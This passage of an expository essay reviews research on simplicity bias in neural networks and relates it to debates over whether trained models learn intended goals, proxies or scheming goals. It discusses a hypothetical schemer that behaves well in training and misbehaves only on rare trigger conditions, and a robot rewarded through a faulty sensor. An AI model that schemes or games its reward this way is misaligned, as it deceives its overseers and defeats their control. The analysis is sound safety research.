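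| Random flips before the class changes | about 330 | 2 |

The second row has a simple explanation. Let Q be the square of the typical size of a random network's output before the network reduces it to a class. One flip moves this output by a random amount whose average square is at most about 4Q/n. If the movements are independent, their average squares add up, so the average squared movement after h flips is at most about 4hQ/n. It therefore can't reach Q before about n/4 flips, and until then the output usually stays on the same side of zero. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, De Palma and colleagues found that changing the class took closer to n/3 flips.

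The proofs assume extremely wide networks, but the simulations agreed with them for strings of about 100 bits or more. Neither the proofs nor the simulations cover the seven-input network, so the theorem and the counting experiment support each other with evidence from different cases.

The theorem also implies that random networks rarely compute parity, a simple function that returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. A one-line program computes parity, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random network computing it shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer. Based on program length alone, we would expect parity to be common, but its probability is far below the upper bound given earlier.

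### Order and chaos

The guarantee is weaker for some other activation functions. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the distance to the other class still grows with n at the same rate. But De Palma and colleagues note that for some settings the constant factor in this distance can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, which could cancel much of the effect in a real network.

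Mingard and colleagues used this property of tanh to weaken the bias. They took a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and drew its weights from bell curves with widths from 1 to 8. The network is "ordered" when the curve is narrow and becomes "chaotic" as it widens, so that a small difference between two inputs can grow as it passes through the layers. The network could express the same functions in both regimes, but the prior over them changed. Widening the curve had almost no effect on a ReLU network.

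To see how much it changed, they added up the probabilities of all the functions at each level of complexity. The total, P(K), is the chance that a random network computes a function of complexity K. In the ordered regime, P(K) was nearly constant across K, so as complexity increased, the average probability of a single function fell about as fast as the number of functions grew.

The dispute between Hubinger and Carlsmith depended on how steeply the prior falls with complexity. A flat P(K) corresponds to β = 1, the value Hubinger's calculations assume. This gives him some support, although it concerns the complete functions of a tiny network, not the goals of a large one. When β = 1, the simplest member of a class is also a poor guide to the probability of the whole class.

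In the chaotic regime, P(K) was concentrated on complicated functions, although individual simple functions were still more likely than individual complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, which still gives each a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Spread over roughly 128 bits of complexity, a factor of 10²⁵ (about 2⁸³) corresponds to a β of about 0.65. A difference of ten bits would then give odds of about 90 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 if β were 1. The number of functions grows faster than their probabilities fall, so the total probability at each level of complexity increases by about a quarter with each extra bit.

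"Simplicity bias" can therefore mean two very different things. A prior can favour a simple function over a complicated one by 25 orders of magnitude and still produce complicated functions nearly every time. After training, the chaotic networks also did worse than the ordered ones on simple targets.

### Tasks that need a different bias

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Teney's earlier work on untrained networks, *Neural Redshift* (2024). The earlier paper found that the activation function affects simplicity bias more than any other part of a network's design, and that ReLU is critical to the bias in typical networks. Width affected the range of functions a network could express but not its bias.

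If the activation function largely determines the bias, changing that function should show when the bias helps. Teney and colleagues used an automated search to find the best activation function for each task. They represented the function by its values at about 50 points, trained a network with it, tested the network on unseen examples, and adjusted the values to improve the result. They started some searches from a flat line so that the outcome wouldn't have to resemble ReLU. They then measured each trained network's complexity by adding up every rise and fall in its output along straight lines between training examples.

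For image classification, the search found little improvement. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a slightly smoother curve very similar to GeLU, another popular activation function. Teney and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have spent years choosing designs that do well on images. If so, the usual simplicity bias is partly a product of the tasks that designers cared about.

Other tasks favoured more complicated functions. In one, the network had to output a category's number directly, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten options. ReLU networks did much worse at this, and the new activation functions made up part of the difference. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. The new activation functions closed the gap. In tabular data, a small change in an input,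 such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a network biased towards smooth functions has trouble learning this.

The researchers also made random changes to the parameters of networks they had trained on one of these tables. Around the best network, these changes gave more complicated functions than the one it had learned, so complicated functions were common in that region of parameter space. The number of parameters and the training method don't by themselves guarantee a preference for simplicity.

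Similar results came from arithmetic tasks of the kind that produce grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached the general rule about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay typical of grokking essentially disappeared. An activation function learned jointly from 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

One of the experiments closely resembles the problem of proxy goals. Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, either half was enough to predict the label, just as dry soil and drooping leaves always went together in the greenhouse. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, which is simpler than the photograph. It did no better than chance on test collages where only the photograph matched the label.

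They then learned two new activation functions, one to favour each half of the collage. Switching between them changed which half the network relied on, even though the ambiguous training data stayed the same. The shift towards photographs was incomplete, and with long enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

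## Does the bias survive training?

Randomly drawn weights tend to produce simple functions, at least in ordinary ReLU networks. This helps to predict what a trained network will do only if SGD tends to find the same functions as drawing weights at random and discarding those that don't fit the training data.

### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the two procedures agree. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To keep the functions countable, they identified each one by the labels it gave to 100 other images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) functions that fit the training images perfectly.

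They trained the network a million times from different random starting points and stopped each run after the first pass through the data with no training errors. They estimated P_SGD(f | S) as the share of runs that ended at a function f, and compared it with P_B(f | S), the chance that the draw-and-discard procedure returns f. A random draw would almost never label 10,000 images correctly, so for P_B they sampled a million functions from the Gaussian-process approximation for very wide networks.

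The two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten, for functions far more probable than the average of 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions took up 90% of the probability under both procedures. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian sample. The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, compared with 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. The neural tangent kernel, a mathematical idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approximated the training runs less well, since the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of them.

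The agreement is a little less surprising than it sounds for a comparison among 10³⁰ functions. Mingard and colleagues also found that each test image has its own chance of being misread, roughly independent of the others, so multiplying these chances gives a good estimate of a function's probability. Two procedures that tend to misread the same few digits will therefore also give whole functions similar probabilities. Still, a learner with no bias would get about half the images wrong, and both procedures avoid that in the same way.

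They found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the ionosphere, and for four variants of SGD. More training data strengthened the correlations.

### Where training departs from the prior

The details of training still change the result. Batch size is the number of examples SGD uses for each step. With one variant of SGD, raising it from 32 to 512 raised the average error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then making the steps four times larger lowered the error to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all, but the effects may not be small for the dispute about goals. A factor of ten in probability is about 3.3 bits, and Hubinger valued some safety measures at only one or two bits.

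Training and Bayesian sampling differed more when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks' error on the test images rose to 13.4%, while the Bayesian sample's was 5.8%. The functions that both procedures found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training still found nearly all the functions that the prior favoured, but about three quarters of the runs ended in functions that the Bayesian sample did not include.

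Their explanation is that if a function occupies a vast region of parameter space, SGD probably reaches it from a vast set of starting points. They expect this heuristic to work when the regions differ so much in size that other influences hardly matter. Among functions that fit the MNIST training set, P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Two goals that differ in complexity by ten bits would differ in probability by a factor of only about a thousand, so the heuristic is more likely to fail for them. The agreement is also compatible with path dependence, because the million runs ended at many different functions and only their overall frequencies followed the prior.

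### Guessing until it works

If the prior accounts for most of a network's ability to generalise, networks trained without gradients should generalise too. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, tests several gradient-free methods. The crudest, guess-and-check, draws random parameters until a network gets every training example right. Chiang and colleagues report that the tendency to generalise does not depend strongly on the method. They also confirm, in a small example, that solutions which generalise badly exist but that ordinary SGD does not reveal them.

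*Neural Redshift* (2024) accepts the result but attributes it to the network's design. Random sampling still found good solutions when the researchers changed the measure of training error, but it failed to when they switched to an architecture they had built to have no simplicity bias.

There is now a proof for one version of the idea. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network with W units in each layer and D layers, and choose its parameters uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network, with w units in each of d layers, could also compute the right answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong answer on a new input is then at most about

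w × d × W × D / n

Doubling the width of the large network doubles this limit, although it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. This is because an enormous number of parameter settings make the large network carry out the small network's computation. With enough data, these settings take up far more of parameter space than those that fit the examples but fail elsewhere. The guarantee is stronger when a smaller network could perform the task.

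However, gradient descent sometimes generalises better than guess-and-check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that gradient descent does better in wide models. Guess-and-check improves as the model gets deeper. The paper describes its title question as open for networks that are both wide and deep.

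All of this work measures errors on new inputs of the same kind as the training examples. The greenhouse robot that waters drooping plants is as good by that measure as the one that waters dry plants.

### Weakening the bias

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, tests whether changing a network's prior changes the trained result, which none of the experiments above does. It compares the ordered and chaotic tanh networks described earlier, which can express the same functions but favour simple ones to different degrees. When the target was simple, ordered networks trained on half of the 128 input patterns usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while chaotic networks trained on the same number usually settled on a more complicated one. In a related experiment with 100 training patterns, 10,000 samples included no ordered network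 with a complexity above about 70 and no chaotic network with a complexity below it.

They then predicted the outcome without training anything. Suppose a function is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs. It fits m randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 100 examples about once in 38,000 tries. For each level of complexity K, they took the five most accurate functions they had found, averaged this probability over them, and multiplied by the prior:

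P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ

The first factor depends only on the network, and the second only on the task. Their product matched the main trends in the complexity of 1,000 trained networks, for both ordered and chaotic networks and across several targets and amounts of data.

The formula also explains why weakening the bias modestly does so much damage. By the rough estimate given earlier, the chaotic networks have a β of about 0.65. The functions 50 bits more complicated than the target then have, in total, about 2^(0.35 × 50), or 185,000, times the prior probability of those at the target's own level. The training data have to overcome that advantage, which would not exist if β were 1.

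Both kinds of network did badly on very complicated targets, so the stronger bias helps only because the targets people care about tend to be simple. When Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more chaotic networks again generalised worse, and the gap narrowed as more of the labels were corrupted. These systems were too large to calculate the second factor, so the results resemble the earlier ones but do not count as a successful prediction.

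### The referees' objections

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains a sharp disagreement over how much can be learned from the small network. One referee called seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units extremely unrealistic and never changed their mind. Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. Their network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions and can easily be made to overfit, so the question of why it usually doesn't still arises. They also added an experiment with 128 inputs, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complicated ones, and networks with slightly more widely spread starting weights did not generalise at all.

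Another referee wanted a statistical test of the agreement between predicted and trained networks, and got one only after asking twice. A third pointed out that theorists already understand generalisation in infinitely wide networks fairly well, because these networks reduce to older methods called kernels. Mingard and colleagues replied that kernel theory can be used to calculate the error on a task but does not yet explain why networks suit the tasks people give them.

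Their concession about feature learning in these exchanges matters more for goals than the complaint about size. Infinitely wide networks of this kind do not learn features, meaning that training does not build new internal representations of the data. Mingard and colleagues regard feature learning as a second-order improvement, but in the published paper they also suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training method adds. A pointer to what the head gardener wants needs a learned representation to point to, so a close match between SGD and a Gaussian process in classifying digits as odd or even is weak evidence about how a network would acquire such a pointer.

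### Simplicity against evidence

The prior favours a simple function by a fixed amount, while the evidence against a function that makes mistakes grows with every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, build a theory of trained networks on this difference. They treat learning as a search for the shortest complete description of the training labels. Someone who wants to send the labels to a colleague who already has the inputs could first send a model and then send whatever corrections the model's predictions require. Leaving out the randomness that no model could predict, the total cost is

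total bits = model bits + N × excess bits per example

where N is the number of examples. The excess is zero for a model that predicts as well as possible.

Suppose a simple rule takes 200 bits and has an excess of 0.05 bits per example, while a complicated rule takes 1,200 bits and has none.

| Training examples | Simple rule | Complicated rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **250** | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | **700** | 1,200 |
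| 20,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 1,700 | **1,200** |
| 100,000 | 5,200 | **1,200** |

The two rules are tied when 0.05 × N = 1,000, so the preference switches at N = 20,000. A rule has an excess of 0.05 bits per example if it is wrong about once in 180 examples and its predicted probabilities match that error rate. Only about 110 examples that contradict the simple rule are therefore enough to cancel its 1,000-bit advantage.

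### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, training a small network to classify each digit as below five or as five and above. In one experiment, the digit's shape determined the answer, but they also coloured the digits red or green so that colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn than shape. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape.

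In a second experiment, more data shifted the networks away from the intended feature, the shape of the digit. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. Colour alone was useless, because red meant "five or more" in half the images and "less than five" in the other half. A pattern in the last column of pixels indicated which half an image belonged to, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate number of images, but with many more they learned the patterns, which together with colour predicted even the flipped labels.

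Across many versions of these tasks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch from one feature to another. Marty and colleagues used small networks and toy images because their method of measuring model bits requires training a network from scratch many times.

That method counts a feature as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The correlation therefore shows that we can predict which of two available features a network will use from how fast it learns each one separately, but it does not show that networks prefer features with short programs.

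When two features predict the labels equally well, their excess bits are the same, so more data of the same kind never causes a switch. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues reported such a case in *The pitfalls of simplicity bias in neural networks* (2020), where trained networks ignored a complex feature that was as predictive as a simple one. The collages of digits and photographs that Teney and colleagues used are another example.

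### When simplicity decides between goals

If the same accounting applies to goals, a goal that is ΔK bits simpler than its rival keeps its advantage only while N × e is smaller than ΔK, where N is the number of training examples and e is the extra loss per example, in bits, from the mistakes the simpler goal causes. In the greenhouse, e is zero until the firm brings in cacti. If one plant in every 180 were a cactus, e would be about 0.05. N × e would then reach 50 bits, Carlsmith's upper limit for a pointer, after 1,000 plants, five or six of them cacti. Simplicity would therefore decide between two proxies, or between a proxy and the intended goal, only if both fit the training data almost equally well.

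Pre-training could make the switch happen after fewer examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has already learned about many environments needs fewer additional bits for a complicated solution. If the complicated rule in the table needed 250 bits instead of 1,200, the two rules would be tied after 1,000 examples. Carlsmith makes the same point about goals in his argument about pointers.

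More data favours the intended goal only if that goal earns the most reward. Suppose the greenhouse robot's reward comes from a moisture sensor that misreads certain pots. A robot that waters the pots the sensor reads as dry will earn more than one that waters dry plants, and the difference will grow with every faulty reading, as it did for the networks that memorised the pixel patterns. A preference for simplicity could still favour the intended goal for a while if the sensor's faults take many bits to describe.

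If a schemer behaves perfectly in training, e stays at zero, so a ten-bit advantage is still ten bits after a billion examples.

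## Which measure of simplicity do networks follow?

A schemer's ten-bit advantage is a difference in program length. Most experiments on simplicity bias used other measures, such as how well a function's outputs compress or how often they change. These measures usually rank functions similarly, so researchers can often call a function "simple" without saying which measure they mean. When the rankings differ, which of two goals is simpler can depend on the measure.

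### What each measure counts

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith names the two measures that he and Hubinger use when they argue about goals. He calls Hubinger's measure, program length, "re-writing simplicity", and it is close to Kolmogorov complexity. He calls his own measure, the number of parameters a network uses, "parameter simplicity", though he leaves open how to count them.

He also warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling something simple because it is probable. He suspected this circularity in the theoretical bound on P(f).

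The parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, measures the parameters' size rather than their number. Weight decay pushes it down throughout training. Hubinger had this sort of penalty in mind when he allowed that regularisation might change a schemer's goal.

The remaining measures use only the function's inputs and outputs:

- Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the pieces a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string of outputs.
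- Formula size is the number of operations in the shortest logical formula for the function. Experimenters usually require the formula to be an "or" of several "ands". Circuit size is similar, but a circuit can reuse intermediate results.
- Entropy measures how evenly the outputs divide between zeros and ones.
- Average sensitivity is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. Belrose and Pope rely on a bias against sensitivity when they argue that networks are unlikely to scheme.
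- The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which at least one flip changes the output.
- Frequency content describes how much of a function consists of rapid variation and how much of gradual change.

### Parity on three bits

Parity, which returns 1 if its input has an odd number of ones, has a very short program. The program starts with 0 and switches between 0 and 1 every time it reads a one.

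Parity is also as sensitive as a function can be. The input 011 has two 1s, so its parity is 0. Flipping the first, second or third bit gives 111, 001 or 010 respectively, all of which have parity 1. A flip always adds or removes a single 1, so it always changes the parity. Every three-bit input therefore has a sensitivity of 3.

The table compares parity with three other functions. Majority returns 1 if there are more ones than zeros.

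| Function | Outputs for 000 to 111 | Entropy | Average sensitivity | Critical sample ratio | "Ands" in the shortest formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 00000000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bit | 00001111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 00010111 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

(A single variable counts as one "and".)

The last three functions have the same entropy. The critical sample ratio is as high for the first bit as for parity, because in both cases every input has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. The ratio is lower for majority, because no single flip changes the output for 000 or 111.

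Formula size and circuit size also rank parity differently. Written as an "or of ands", seven-bit parity needs a separate "and" for each of the 64 inputs that return 1, which is the most any seven-bit function can need. A circuit can compute it with six exclusive-or gates, each of which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Lempel-Ziv complexity places parity in between. Its 128 outputs split into about 13 pieces, compared with about 20 for a typical random string of that length.

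Average sensitivity is closely related to frequency. If we write the two values of each bit as 1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, and any function is a weighted sum of such products. Majority on three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The squares of the weights add up to 1. Average sensitivity is the average number of bits per product, weighted by those squares. Here that gives ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5, as in the table. Products of many bits act like high frequencies. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use this identity to connect a bias against sensitivity with the preference for low frequencies that others have found in other kinds of network.

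### What networks do with parity

De Palma and colleagues had already shown that random ReLU networks almost never compute parity on long strings. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared two sequence-reading designs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022). An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes all the symbols together and combines information from different positions using a mechanism called attention.

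They drew the parameters of 10 million small networks of each kind and checked what the networks did with five-bit strings. About one LSTM in 30,000 computed parity, which is more than 60,000 times the rate expected from choosing functions at random. None of the transformers did. At the LSTMs' rate, there would have been about 330. (The result doesn't show that transformers compute parity less often than chance, since 10 million random functions would probably not include parity either.)

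They then trained both designs on 30,000 strings of 40 bits. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers failed. When the answer was the parity of only four of the bits, transformers generalised well, even with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. LSTMs fitted every training example but did little better than guessing on new strings.

The four-bit version has a longer program than full parity but lower sensitivity. Its program has to specify which four of the 40 positions matter, which takes about 16 extra bits because there are 91,390 possibilities. Its average sensitivity is only 4, compared with 40 for full parity. The transformers learned the four-bit version, while the LSTMs learned full parity. An LSTM can compute full parity by flipping one item in its memory whenever it reads a one, so a function that is hard for a transformer can be easy for an LSTM.

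Bhattamishra and colleagues say the bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on the four-bit task. They also report two results that count against their hypothesis. Transformers trained to classify the sentiment of text were no less sensitive than LSTMs, and the two designs performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that a bias toward low-sensitivity functions makes transformers worse at learning some functions when the input bits themselves are noisy.

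### Why transformers avoid sensitive functions

Transformers can represent parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer cannot compute it for long strings but constructs a four-layer transformer that can. But such a solution is hard to find by training, and Hahn and Rofin explain why.

Attention averages information over all n positions, so flipping one bit usually changes the result by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify this change until it reverses the answer. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a layer's values by their spread, which greatly magnifies small differences when the spread is close to zero. But even a slight change to the parameters usually makes the spread larger, and the network then computes a much less sensitive function.

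Hahn and Rofin prove a lower limit on this fragility. Suppose a transformer's outputs are always 1 or −1, and someone changes its parameters very slightly in a random direction. For very long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that is small in wide networks. For parity the ratio is n/n = 1, so a tiny change to the parameters does serious damage. For majority, average sensitivity grows only as fast as √n, so the ratio shrinks towards zero and the theorem gives no reason to expect fragility. The parameter settings that compute highly sensitive functions therefore take up very little of parameter space, which makes P(f) small. They also lie in steep, narrow valleys of the training error, which SGD has trouble finding.

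Their experiments fit this account. In transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the fragility of parity increased steadily with length, while that of majority and of the first bit stayed far lower. They also trained transformers on part of the table of a random ten-bit function and used them to predict the rest of its 1,024 outputs. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. New transformers trained on the full tables of the completed functions were also less fragile than those trained on the full tables of the originals.

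The same experiments show that a low parameter norm doesn't mean a network computes a simple function. A transformer can compute parity with large parameters and moderate magnification, or with smaller parameters and more magnification. After transformers had learned parity on 25 bits, weight decay kept reducing their norm while the magnification grew exponentially, and they still computed parity.

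Hahn and Rofin's results concern single outputs and very long inputs. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) points out that the theory covers only functions of bits in which every input is equally likely, a condition ordinary text does not meet. Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) extended the idea beyond such functions. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity goes with greater robustness and flatter minima.

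Even when inputs are bits, average sensitivity may not be quite the right measure. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that once inputs are long enough, a wide random transformer almost certainly has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Only about 63% of functions chosen uniformly at random have such an input, so random transformers are biased toward functions that do. Parity has no such inputs, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, even though its average sensitivity is only 1 and its program is extremely short. Both therefore occupy a zero share of parameter space in the limit of long inputs. Majority has a higher average sensitivity than the first-bit function but very many such inputs, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies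 a positive share.

This order matches the critical sample ratio better than it matches average sensitivity or program length. But in the experiments, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function on strings of moderate length, so the theorem may matter only for much longer inputs.

### A short program with random-looking output

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small seed into a long string with no visible pattern. Suppose the generator is 2,000 bits long, the seed is 100 bits, and the output is a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 2,100 bits, but a Lempel-Ziv algorithm could barely compress it. Similarly, a short program can generate the digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv finds almost no pattern in them to compress.

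If the prior over functions followed Kolmogorov complexity, pseudorandom functions would be far more probable than truly random ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues found no function that was both common and hard for Lempel-Ziv to compress, and they did not expect networks to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator. Their sample of 10⁸ random networks could only reveal functions with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ or more, so pseudorandom functions could still have some smaller advantage. Even if they do, training is unlikely to find them, because it is a fairly fast procedure and people design these generators so that no fast procedure can predict the next bit from the earlier ones.

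Lempel-Ziv complexity can also miss patterns that networks do learn. In an appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues report that networks did better than guessing on some target functions with the highest Lempel-Ziv scores. Those targets came from other random networks, so they probably had some hidden structure. On truly random targets, the networks did no better than guessing. Lempel-Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which is not a property of the function, although the effect is negligible for simple orderings.

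In the appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues compare Lempel-Ziv complexity with entropy, formula size, the critical sample ratio and "generalisation complexity", which sums the effects of flipping one bit and flipping two. All of these measures correlated with one another, but not perfectly, and the researchers did not settle which best captures the regularities of real data. Their experiment on targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, described earlier, suggests that entropy is a poorer guide than Lempel-Ziv or generalisation complexity.

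Bhattamishra and colleagues found similar correlations in random transformers and LSTMs. But both comparisons used functions computed by random networks. Such networks may rarely compute functions like parity, on which the measures disagree. Agreement in these samples therefore doesn't show that one measure can substitute for another when the functions are agents' policies.

### Broad shapes and fine detail

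Sensitivity to single bits has no direct equivalent for photographs. Teney and colleagues measured how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two inputs. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) object in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* that this measure confuses complicated functions with simple ones that have large outputs. For example, a steep linear function scores higher than a gentle wave, although the wave is more complicated.

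They studied CLIP models, which match images to written descriptions. They split each image into low, middle and high frequencies, where low frequencies carry gradual changes across the picture and high frequencies carry fine detail. They then blended one image into another within a single band and measured how much the model's score changed. Their measure of simplicity bias is

sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

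Doubling all the outputs leaves this ratio unchanged.

Chang and colleagues varied the bias by replacing the activation function with smoother versions. In one model the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32, while the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely because the model became less sensitive to fine detail. In a larger model the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with one dip. They assumed that smoother activation functions make a model simpler, so the test shows that the ratio responds to smoothing but not that it tracks description length. Models with a stronger bias did better on unfamiliar kinds of image but were worse at resisting images altered to fool them.

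### What this means for goals

Arguments about goals most often measure simplicity by program length. But where program length and sensitivity predict different results, program length predicts poorly, at least for transformers. None of this work compared agents with different goals, so what follows is inference.

"Water dry plants" and "water drooping plants" take about the same amount of code once the greenhouse robot has both concepts. But drooping changes the whole outline of a plant, while dry soil might show up on camera only as a change in fine texture. A network biased towards low frequencies would then favour "water drooping plants", even if "water dry plants" had a slightly shorter description.

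The two measures can also rank goals in opposite orders. "Go to the nearest exit" has a shorter program than "go to the exit beside the loading bay", but it may give a more sensitive policy, because moving one wall can change which exit is nearest and send the agent in the opposite direction. An agent with the second goal would still head for the loading bay.

Planning tends to make behaviour sensitive to small changes in the input. Closing one door anywhere along a route can reverse a planner's first turn, even if the planner's code is short, whereas an agent that keeps heading north ignores most doors. A bias towards low sensitivity could therefore favour the fixed rule even where the planner is the shorter program. This weakens the argument that networks will learn to search because search compresses behaviour well.

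A bias toward low average sensitivity gives little reason to think networks are unlikely to scheme, because a schemer would change its behaviour only rarely, and a rare change adds very little to average sensitivity. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 particular yes-or-no features are all present. Of the 1,048,576 combinations of those features, there are only 21 where flipping one feature changes the model's behaviour: the one with all 20 present and the 20 with exactly one missing. The misbehaviour adds 40 / 1,048,576, or about 0.00004, to the average sensitivity, while a model whose behaviour depended on a single switch would have an average sensitivity of 1. Belrose and Pope's argument that networks are unlikely to scheme would need a bias against sharp changes on particular inputs, however rare those inputs are.

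Reasoning in writing may also weaken the penalty on planners. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to compute parity one bit at a time, writing down each intermediate answer. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays low however long the string is. Even for strings of about 300 bits, the solutions were much less fragile than those found without written steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) likewise notes that written reasoning greatly reduces the problem. If the same holds for planning, a bias against sensitivity would mostly discourage plans that a model has to work out in a single pass, and would do little to prevent a language model from planning step by step in text.

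## How the choice of reference machine changes which goal is simpler

Even if networks favoured short programs, despite the evidence from parity, we would still need to choose a language to write the programs in before we could predict which of two goals a network would learn. This choice can matter when the goals' programs differ in length by only a few dozen bits. The invariance theorem, usually cited to show that the choice hardly matters, limits how much it can change a program's length, but the limit is too loose to settle such close comparisons.

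### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on machines U and V. The invariance theorem says that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c is the length of a translator, a program that lets one machine run programs written for the other. (If the translators in the two directions have different lengths, c is the longer one.)

To prove this, take the shortest program for x on V and put the translator in front of it. The result runs on U and outputs x, so K_U(x) can't exceed K_V(x) by more than the translator's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped. In each direction, the same translator handles every program, so its length doesn't depend on x.

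For very long strings, the choice of machine therefore makes little difference. If c is 10,000 bits, two machines can disagree about the complexity of a billion-bit string by at most 0.001% of its length. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the machines' complexities per symbol converge if we fix the machines and look at longer and longer strings, but that the difference can be as large as we like if we fix the string and then choose the machines. When we compare two goals, the strings are short and fixed, and we still have to choose a machine.

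The theorem gives an even weaker guarantee about which of two goals is simpler. Moving to another machine could make one goal c bits longer and the other c bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees that two machines agree on the order only if the goals differ in length by more than 2c bits on one of them.

### Coins and right-hand edges

The video-game agent that ran to the far right could have had the goal of reaching the rightmost cell, while its developers wanted it to reach the coin. Both goals could be described in either of two complete programming languages, each with 32 commands of 5 bits. The coin language has a command for the coin but has to describe the rightmost cell as the cell with the largest column number. The edge language has a command for the rightmost cell but has to describe the coin as a small, round, yellow object.

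| Goal | Coin language | Edge language |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | reach, coin: **10 bits** | reach, object, small, round, yellow: 25 bits |
| Reach the rightmost cell | reach, cell, largest, column: 20 bits | reach, rightmost: **10 bits** |

If each bit halves the probability, the coin language favours the coin by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, and the edge language favours the rightmost cell by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 to 1.

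Suppose the languages also number their commands differently. A translator then needs a list of 32 five-bit entries, which takes 160 bits. It also needs a definition of the missing command and instructions for converting a program. If this brings each translator to 300 bits, the theorem guarantees the same order only for goals more than 600 bits apart. The goals in the table are 10 or 15 bits apart, and even Carlsmith's upper limit for a pointer was 50 bits. Translators between real programming languages would usually be much longer than 300 bits.

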